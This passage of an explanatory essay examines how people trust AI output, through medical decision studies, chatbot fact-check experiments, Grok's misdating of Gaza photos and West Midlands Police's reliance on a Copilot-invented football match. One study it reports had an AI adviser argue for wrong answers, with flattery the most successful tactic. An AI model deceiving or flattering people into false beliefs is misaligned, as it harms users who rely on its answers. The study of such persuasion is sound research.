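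These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read the passage more generously.

The results also give a rough likelihood ratio, in Goldman's sense, for a physician's agreement with CORA. Physicians who initially disagreed with CORA switched to its answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and 35% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.8. When they saw support in the citations, the figures were 77% and 65%, a ratio of only 1.2, so a physician's change of mind was then almost no evidence that CORA was right.

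### What experience protects against

The largest measured effect of experience comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

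| Radiologists | Usual share of mammograms rated correctly | Share when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so experience mainly helped radiologists resist bad suggestions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were about 26 percentage points more accurate than the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

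Experts can resist bad advice because they recognise it or because they discount advice in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Misleading AI cut accuracy by 17.2 points among non-experts in an art task and by 7.1 points among professionals in a dermatology task. When the AI was wrong, the professionals kept a correct answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, the professionals changed their answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison is loose. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their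 first diagnosis.

Better evidence that experts use judgement comes from intensive care. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Following the AI's advice every time would have produced an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions.

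When the advice was poor, the physicians tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, with slightly more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication, and these adjusted plans were often good. But they adopted the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose the same plan in 8.0%, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. One physician wrote that the AI made them think more about the patient because it felt as if someone were watching.

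Adjustment works for a drug dose because the right answer may be close to the wrong one. An invented event or reference has no correct version to adjust it to, so the expert has to notice that it is false and remove it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft of a hospital note recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited the draft deleted them, and the least experienced doctor left them in. This is a single error, but it suggests that doctors catch inventions well when they have the facts in front of them. Missing information is harder to catch, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, because the doctor has to notice something that isn't there.

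### Scientists editing AI-written abstracts

Experts who pass on AI material often edit a draft instead of choosing a diagnosis. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people change a draft. The study recruited 297 people with a background in computer science, mostly students, and gave each of them three abstracts to revise for an imaginary conference. Some were the original abstracts of published papers, and GPT-4o wrote the others from extracts of the same papers. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their edited version.

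Participants who did not know the source edited the AI-written abstracts less than the human-written ones, by about 245 characters compared with 310, and found the AI text more readable. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily, which Hazra and colleagues take as a hint that experience in academic writing helps people recognise the peculiarities of AI text.

Participants made fewer edits when told that a human had written the abstract, changing about 248 characters. They also made fewer when told that AI had written it, changing about 211, but that drop was not statistically significant. Knowing that a text came from AI therefore did not lead people to edit it more. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI abstracts whose editors knew the source and 71% of those whose editors did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

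The amount of editing is a poor measure of checking, because deleting one sentence can remove a serious error that a thorough polish might miss. Many of the changes concerned style, and the researchers had verified the extracts the AI abstracts were based on, so there may have been few factual mistakes to find.

Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, also did not test whether people can detect errors, since all the material in their study was fact-checked. They asked 30 university students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering, for their views on eight topics, some of which required knowledge of chemistry. The students read a mixture of AI-generated and human-written information. Those with relevant training said that it let them check claims quickly and made them harder to mislead. Students without it tended to rely on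 the conclusions in the material and keep their first opinion. The researchers had swapped the source labels on half of the topics, and no participant noticed any trace of AI, even when reading about their own field.

### When advice does more good than harm

Correct AI advice improves doctors' decisions. When Gaube and colleagues gave doctors only correct advice on chest X-rays, marking the relevant area of the image raised the accuracy of non-radiologists by 5.7% and that of radiologists by a non-significant 3.4%. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. In the dermatology study, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers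 and abandoned 23 right ones.

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and what the doctor does about it. Let *a* be the doctor's accuracy without AI and *e* the AI's error rate. Let *r* be how often she corrects her own mistake after seeing right advice, and *w* how often she abandons a right answer after seeing wrong advice. If the AI is equally likely to err on cases that she would get right and cases that she would get wrong, then

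change in accuracy = (1 − a) × (1 − e) × r − a × e × w

The first product is the mistakes the AI helps her correct, and the second is the mistakes it causes. In the dermatology study, *r* was 0.643, *w* was 0.354, and CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. The formula predicts a gain of about 13 points, close to the observed 11.8. Setting the change to zero gives the error rate above which the advice does harm. The thresholds below are for doctors who differ in unaided accuracy but respond to advice in the same way.

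| Doctor's accuracy without AI | AI error rate above which advice lowers accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70.8% | 43% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 9% |

An accurate doctor makes few mistakes that an AI could correct, and wrong advice could change many of her right answers, so she needs a more accurate AI than a weak doctor does. If she is less likely to follow wrong advice, the AI can make more errors and still help her, but in the comparison of art and dermatology, the people who resisted wrong advice more also learned less from good advice.

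When AI errors are rare, they can do very little harm even if doctors sometimes accept them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error.

It also matters which cases the AI gets wrong. Errors do little harm in cases that doctors would have got wrong anyway. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but lost that advantage in several kinds of complex case. This pattern is more troubling, because a doctor who learns to trust such a system on routine patients will trust it too much on the difficult ones.

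Even when AI helps, doctors often filter its output less well than their signatures imply. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials, by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone. In the earlier trial from Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, who had rejected some of its correct advice. Accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones are both evidence against the idea that a doctor's review makes AI advice more reliable.

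Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 consultations in Kenya in which clinicians, mostly clinical officers without a medical degree, had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Physician reviewers judged 115 of the AI responses potentially harmful, and in 67 of these cases some or all of the advice appeared in the final patient record. In 118 consultations, possibly including some of the same ones, the AI had helped reduce a risk present in the clinician's first notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

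A later trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Independent reviewers found no sign that the tool had made care less safe.

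## When the trusted name is an AI product

In those trials, the AI's output reached patients through a doctor. Many people instead ask ChatGPT or another chatbot directly and accept the answer because of the product's reputation. The influence of that reputation depends on whether people are comparing the product with a news-rating service, a nurse or a stranger.

### ChatGPT's verdict on political news

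Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people each to rate 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 on accuracy and on how willing they were to share them. One group saw the headlines alone. Another saw ratings of political leaning from GroundNews, a news-rating service, and a third saw the same ratings reversed. The last group saw an assessment by ChatGPT, which labelled each headline accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. The researchers also randomly varied the number of likes, shares and comments.

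Despite the paper's title, the GroundNews ratings raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT close behind. ChatGPT increased willingness to share more than GroundNews did. Likes and shares had no reliable effect on perceived accuracy or willingness to share. The differences between kinds of signal were tiny, explaining about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy ratings, judging by the paper's test statistics.

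The label ChatGPT gave a headline mattered far more. Among people who saw its assessments, the four labels account for about a third of the variation in accuracy ratings. Some of that pattern would have appeared even if nobody had seen the labels, because the headlines ChatGPT called accurate were probably more plausible to begin with, and this analysis does not subtract unaided readers' ratings.

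Readers' politics shaped their response to GroundNews more than their response to ChatGPT. GroundNews ratings raised perceived accuracy when a headline matched the reader's politics and had much less effect when it did not. They persuaded conservatives least, and conservatives became less willing to share headlines. ChatGPT's assessments produced similar accuracy ratings among liberals, moderates and conservatives, although liberals reacted most strongly when it called a headline inaccurate. Moderates rated headlines that matched their outlook about two points higher, while liberals and conservatives barely favored headlines from their own side and rated centrist ones highest.

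However, GroundNews rated political leaning, while ChatGPT judged whether headlines were true. No group saw ChatGPT's verdicts under another name, so the experiment cannot separate trust in the brand from the effect of being told that a headline is false.

### The same health advice from a nurse or a chatbot

In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026) showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze her eggs. The researchers kept the advice the same but attributed it to different sources. Some participants saw answers from a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, while others saw answers from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose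 system not built for clinical use.

| Source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Patient should follow it (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) | Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 | 4.81 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 | 4.76 |

The first two columns cover the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations. The human nurse did better than both AI sources on every measure, and the two AI sources did not differ significantly on any. Both AI sources still scored above the midpoint for competence and benevolence.

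Whether the advice sounded right mattered about as much as who gave it. Half of the participants read advice that fitted common sense, and the other half read accurate advice that went against it, for example that the chest discomfort was probably acid reflux. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, almost exactly the gap between the nurse and ChatGPT, and 0.48 points lower in the chest-pain case. People apparently judge a chatbot's advice, like a nurse's, by whether it fits what they already expect. This protects them poorly against wrong answers that sound sensible, though the study included no wrong answers.

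Trust in the AI nurse also varied with attitudes to medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13), though both correlations were weak. Ratings of ChatGPT hardly varied with scepticism. The researchers suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it seemed to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment.

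### Advisers with a track record

People who use a chatbot regularly see it get some things right and others wrong, which a single reading cannot capture. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions, one after another, with the same adviser. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and each had a correct answer. The researchers told the adviser whether to argue for that answer or a wrong one.

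In their fourth experiment, 263 US adults made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right either every time or half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The AI persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

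The human advisers' good records may have earned them little trust because they explained their answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants noticed that the consistently correct humans were seldom wrong, but did not rate them as more reliable for it.

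The AI's good record mainly preserved the trust it already had. In the first conversation, before any record existed, the AI changed the minds of 83% of participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the human advisers. The AI's rise from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the AI starts high and falls only when people see it fail.

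The three earlier experiments, with US undergraduates and GPT-4.5, show how much seeing the failures affected whether students adopted the AI's answer. The table gives the share who did so in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Students learned the correct answers | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
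| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently answered correctly | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently answered correctly | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. Most everyday use resembles the rows without feedback, because people tend to ask about things they cannot check and the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear.

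The fact that a chatbot changed someone's mind is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was right. In the fourth experiment, the AI changed people's minds 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Human advisers changed people's minds 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a ratio of about 2. The difference between the AI and the humans on this point was not statistically significant, but both ratios are far below the 19 that the hypothetical reader assigns to an expert who has checked.

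No money depended on the participants' answers, and the AI was arguing as persuasively as it could, which an ordinary chatbot may not do. The instructions called it only "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to it in the fourth experiment recognised that it was an AI, so the results concern trust in a recognisable AI and not in a particular product.

### Why people take a machine's word

One proposed explanation is that people think of machines as neutral. This fits ChatGPT's similar results across party lines. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Grok on the social network X, also found that users ask Grok to settle disputes over wars, vaccines and elections. Landrum and colleagues tested the idea by giving some versions of the egg-freezing advice a conservative or liberal slant. Participants did not find the AI sources less politically biased than the nurse,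 but most saw no political bias in any version, so the AI had little room to look more neutral. A reputation for neutrality probably helps most where the alternatives look partisan, as news organisations do to many readers.

People also carry trust in an AI from one kind of task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed by task. When participants' estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was 10 percentage points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then revised their beliefs at about half the rate Bayes' rule implies.

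The experiment varied the task, not the difficulty, but the same habit would lead people to carry trust from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose a chatbot is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and nine in ten of a user's questions are easy. It is then right about 94% of the time overall. A user who expects that accuracy on hard questions, where she most needs help, overestimates the chatbot by 34 percentage points.

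Errors on hard questions do little to correct this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lowered their estimate of a system's accuracy more after errors on easy tasks than on hard ones. Users may never notice an error on a hard task, and they tend to excuse it if they do, whereas an error on an easy task surprises them and they can recognise it without help.

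A third explanation is fluent wording. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw only a one-line message giving the AI assistant's answer, while others could discuss the question with it. The message alone persuaded 17% of them to give up an answer they had confidently got right, compared with about 3% who would have switched by chance. The conversation persuaded 42%. So people gave some weight to an AI's unexplained answer, but its arguments persuaded more of them. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, while appeals to authority were associated with failure.

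Polished writing alone does not make people believe a claim. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) showed each of 99 Polish students one of three equally polished conversations about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. The accurate one scored 5.30 out of 7 for credibility. One claiming that exercise "detoxifies the brain" scored 3.73, and one claiming that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign nerves scored 3.36. The false answers in the physics and probability questions were harder to recognise, since students got about half the questions wrong even without help.

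### A general label and a familiar product

Doctors and teachers lose trust by disclosing AI use, probably because people expected them to do the work themselves. ChatGPT's assessment of a headline replaced nobody's work and gave a second opinion to readers who would otherwise have had no assessment. The licensed nurse beat both AI sources, but GPT-5 easily beat untrained strangers. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) compared AI with ordinary authors and found that people rated news articles and social media posts about the same whether the label named AI or a human, with a slight preference for human-written posts.

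A general "AI" label also leaves readers to imagine what kind of system was involved, while a product name reminds them of their experience with it. Landrum and colleagues think this familiarity may explain why ChatGPT did as well as an AI nurse with supposedly better training. They did not test this, and participants may have thought all AI systems were much alike.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) provides better evidence that the brand matters. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by AI models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, but not to Perplexity, an AI search product. Among X users who ask for fact-checks, Republicans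 are much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok and much less likely to ask Perplexity. An AI product can evidently lose its reputation for neutrality even if AI in general is still seen as neutral.

### A chatbot's answer as proof

Users of X can tag Grok beneath a post to ask whether it is true, and Grok replies publicly a few seconds later. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

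In the summer of 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of a malnourished child after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed there was "no starvation in Gaza". AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* recounts that a user asked Grok what year the images were from, and its reply placed them in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. According to DW, the German broadcaster, users then flooded the senator's post with the claim that the picture had nothing to do with Gaza. A journalist had in fact taken the photographs in Gaza in July 2025, and they were available from news agencies such as the Associated Press.

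The users relied on Grok to identify where the picture came from. Checking its answer took no special expertise, since the agencies' records gave the place and date. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, the people who repeated the reply added no evidence for it. DW also found that Grok repeated the error in French, which a user might easily have mistaken for confirmation.

They would have found no warning in Grok's general record. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a comparison on 188 posts in which the Grok-3 model agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A user could reasonably conclude that Grok is about as good as a fact-checker on typical posts, and then wrongly trust it to date a photograph.

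The error also harmed the reputations of people who had told the truth. Al-Monitor (2025) carried an Agence France-Presse report about a different photograph, which the agency's photographer Omar al-Qattaa took of a starving girl in Gaza. Grok also misidentified this one as taken in Yemen, almost seven years earlier. Critics accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament who had posted it, of spreading disinformation.

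Politicians also cite chatbots in debate. On 2 June 2026, the Canadian member of parliament Mark Gerretsen told the House of Commons that he had photographed an opposition motion, asked AI what it thought of it, and would read out the reply (openparliament.ca, 2026). Because he disclosed both the source and the question, his listeners knew more than they would have if he had read the reply without saying it came from AI. They still could not tell whether repeating or rewording the question would have produced a different answer.

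## West Midlands Police and the football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a council safety group in Birmingham a report explaining why supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The report included a Maccabi match against West Ham United that never took place. Neither the group nor the chief constable knew that some of the report came from Microsoft Copilot, whereas Mark Gerretsen's listeners in the Canadian House of Commons knew he was reading out a chatbot's reply.

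The group first decided on the ban a week before it received the report containing the match a chatbot had invented, so the invented match did not cause that decision. But when the group made it, its chair already had a police letter containing false claims about Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, and some of the letter's information came from an AI search.

### The group and its police advisers

A safety advisory group is a local committee of council officials, emergency services, event organisers and others that discusses public safety at events. The idea goes back to Lord Taylor's inquiry into the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a crush at a Sheffield stadium that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. According to the Emergency Planning College's *The UK GPG to WSAG Part 1* (2015), a good-practice guide, Taylor recommended that local authorities set up such groups to help them apply the safety laws for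 sports grounds. Under the College of Policing's *Events* (2013), its professional guidance for officers, a safety advisory group should be the first point of reference for anyone planning a public event.

The group only advises, and the council makes the decision through the conditions it attaches to a ground's safety certificate. But according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a House of Commons inquiry, the police did the most to bring about this ban.

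The police had good reasons to worry about the match. In early September they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the fixture. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, and the Home Affairs Committee both accepted that the risk was real. The force still planned to receive the visiting fans until 1 October, when one of its officers held a video meeting with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious violence.

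Nobody recorded that meeting. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 6 January, contains the account of Mick Wilkinson, the chief inspector who attended the meeting. He turned his notes into an email, which he sent on 9 October. He then disposed of the notes, and Cooke could not establish what the Dutch officers had said or how Wilkinson had understood it.

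### Four dates in October

On 7 October, the silver commander, who plans how to carry out the gold commander's strategy, briefed the safety advisory group orally. Cooke reviewed the recording and found nothing materially inaccurate apart from another officer's mistake about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. The police already preferred a ban. An MP later read out minutes in which the police gave this preference "in the absence of intelligence", citing conversations with other police and professional judgement. Officers replied that they had described the Dutch meeting to the group and that the minutes had left it out.

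The group's chair wrote to the force on 9 October to ask for clearer reasons, because someone had challenged the proposal. The gold commander replied by letter on 10 October, blaming Maccabi fans for burning Palestinian flags and claiming that people had been "thrown into the river" and that the disorder had been organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee found that some of the information in this letter came from an AI search.

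On 16 October, other officers briefed the group orally and, according to Cooke, did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. The group confirmed its advice, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day to say that Maccabi fans should receive no tickets.

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, publicly called this the wrong decision. The chair then asked the police for a written report so the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October. The silver commander wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. It contained far more material than the oral briefings, and Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in it.

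| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
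| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mentioned one alleged assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
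| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### Which claims came from AI

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to AI, through the interviewee who named Copilot.

The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them to the safety group and to MPs. It did not list these claims, and the only clue to which they were is in a footnote. As evidence that officers repeated AI-sourced material to MPs, the committee cites an exchange about the 500 to 600 fans, the 200 with military links and the people thrown into the river. One or more of these three claims may therefore have come from Copilot.

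At least one number, 5,000 officers, seems to have come from a person rather than AI, though there are two accounts of how. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the West Midlands force, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that 5,000 was the silver commander's assumption about a policing operation of three or four days. He acknowledged that nobody had checked it with Amsterdam.

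### Did the AI claims lead to the ban?

Cooke attributes the ban of 16 October to the two oral briefings, which were largely accurate. He was satisfied from the recordings that the police had based their advice on the likelihood of wide-ranging protests as well as football violence. But he also thought that the inaccurate claims in the written documents would have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The claims could therefore have influenced the advice even though nobody mentioned them that day.

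Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took over as gold commander on 17 October, told MPs that officers had presented their online research at the first gold meeting, while they were still planning to receive the fans. The earliest of the four gold meetings Cooke reviewed was on 17 September. If O'Hara meant the search that produced the invented West Ham match, senior officers had heard of the match about a month before the safety group did. He also wrongly told the hearing that AI had not been used in that search.

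The Home Affairs Committee gave the false claims more weight. It called the police's view of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point", a phrase from a review by the UK Football Policing Unit. It concluded that the force had relied on inaccurate information, some of it AI-generated, when it judged Maccabi fans to be unusually dangerous. It said it was difficult to pinpoint why the inaccurate account had taken hold, and did not conclude that AI had caused the ban.

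The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, made the connection more directly in an update on its investigation, which said that the briefing of 24 October had underpinned the decision to ban the fans. That cannot be true of the decision on 16 October, which came before the briefing. It may be true of the group's later decision to keep the ban, because the chair had said that the group would rely on the written report when it reconsidered the matter.

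The dates suggest that AI mattered more as the process went on. The police had stated their preference for a ban by 7 October, before the first document known to contain AI-sourced claims. The letter of 10 October answered a direct request for reasons and reached the chair before the formal decision, so it may have helped to settle it. On 24 October, the group had the false claims in front of it.

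### How the claims gained authority

Anyone asking Copilot the same question at home could have received the same false answer, but few people would have acted on it. The force included the unchecked search result in a document that senior officers endorsed. Cooke noted that an unusually high number of police attended the group's meetings and that they were unusually senior. He criticised the silver commander and others for asserting their assessment so strongly that, in his view, the group had little or no option but to accept a ban.

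The force had a unit whose job was to check such material. Wilkinson told MPs that "information" is anything that might help officers decide, including online material and conversations, while "intelligence" has been through some kind of assessment. O'Hara said that specialists look for corroboration of intelligence and attach a code that governs how others may handle it. The force had appointed a bronze commander for intelligence for this match, but Cooke found that this commander did not help prepare the report of 24 October, and that some of its contents had never passed through the intelligence unit. The safety group could not tell this from the finished document. Its chair had asked for "robust" information, and the group had every reason to assume that the police had done their usual checks.

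The group did not test the claims either. The committee understood why the group's members would not want to second-guess the police, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The city's mayor had reported on them in November 2024, and the Dutch justice inspectorate in May 2025. The group could have checked the police account against these reports without access to secret intelligence.

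Other people who could have compared the accounts either did not or failed to act on what they found. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who holds the force to account, told the committee on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. In the same session, he quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted the police version.

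Each of the chair's requests for better reasons, which should have been a safeguard, led the police to produce more detailed claims. They spoke in general terms on 7 October, added specific accusations in the letter three days later, and supplied figures, a military connection and a previous match in the report. The committee concluded that the group had given the police an opportunity to "further harden their evidence". A request to see the source of each claim might have exposed the problem, since no fixture record supported the West Ham match and no Dutch document supported the number 5,000.

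The claims then spread beyond the group. One officer told inspectors that the force had based its key media messages on the silver commander's report. In interviews, the police focused on the behaviour of Maccabi fans and said little about the risk of protest or the danger to the fans themselves. The silver commander told the officers who would police the match that the decision was specifically about the travelling fans' behaviour. Cooke put these omissions down to carelessness and found no deliberate distortion. On 21 November, O'Hara repeated the claim about 500 to 600 fans in a letter to Parliament.

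The Sunday Times then obtained a copy of the report and asked the Dutch police about it, which West Midlands Police had not done. The Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account. Cooke found this unsurprising, because only some of the report came from the meeting with them.

### "We do not use AI"

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search.

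Guildford returned on 6 January with a note on the subject and told MPs that the force had found out what happened. "We do not use AI," he said. An officer had looked for Maccabi's previous visits on the police's national football intelligence system, found nothing and then searched Google. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

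The exchange also showed that the officer did not need to search any further. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the system held nothing about Maccabi's matches in Britain because officers file reports only on matches with notable incidents. Maccabi had played in England before, against Chelsea, so the empty search result meant that the police had recorded no trouble. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, asked why the officer had not stopped there. The officer had gone on searching and replaced the correct finding, that there was nothing to report, with an invented match.

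On 12 January, Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. He said that the match had come from Copilot and that he had learned this while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection. He apologised and said that what he had told MPs on 6 January was his honest belief, based on advice he had received. According to UK Parliament's *Football Policing* (2025), the inquiry's list of published documents, Parliament released his letter on the morning of 14 January, the day the government published Cooke's findings.

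The committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford or O'Hara about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee thought someone should have briefed both men. It also criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he had known since 1 December that MPs were interested in AI.

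Guildford had no first-hand knowledge of the search, so the accuracy of his answer to Parliament depended on his briefing. The force could have settled the question in December by asking the person who ran the search and looking at what was on the screen.

### How much blame belongs to Copilot

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Cooke concluded that it had influenced both the content and the strength of the police's advice, and the committee agreed. Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the decision.

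The pattern of mistakes supports this conclusion. All seven errors about Amsterdam in Cooke's list made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going that way would be about 1 in 128. That figure is rough, because the errors were connected and Cooke listed only some of those he found. But careless copying alone would probably have produced at least one mistake in the fans' favour.

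The force also sought few views that might have corrected it. It spoke to Dutch police but apparently not to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Before then, it had spoken to a national Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for local people. Guildford said nobody had sent his force a report on Amsterdam by Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism. Roberts had received it, but did not use it in the risk assessment because he considered the conversation with the Dutch police better evidence.

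Officers who approve any claim that fits their view are, in Goldman's terms, non-discriminating reflectors. Several layers of such officers could sign off a report without making its claims any more likely to be true.

Copilot supplied false claims to people who were inclined to accept them. In the medical trials, automation bias meant that the AI's suggestion pulled doctors away from their own judgement, whereas the police in Birmingham already had a judgement and at least some of Copilot's output agreed with it. The tendency to trust AI and the tendency to favour what one already believes can also reinforce each other, since people have least reason to check a fluent answer that they expected.

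The ban would quite possibly have happened without Copilot. The police already preferred a ban by 7 October, and they regarded the conversation with the Dutch commanders as decisive. Some of their exaggerations, such as turning one injured officer into several, can be explained without software. A chatbot, however, can invent a specific event, with a date and a competition, that no human source had ever mentioned. When a person exaggerates a real incident, others can compare the claim with the record, as the Dutch reports showed. The match was not based on any real event, and it was the easiest of the eight errors to disprove.

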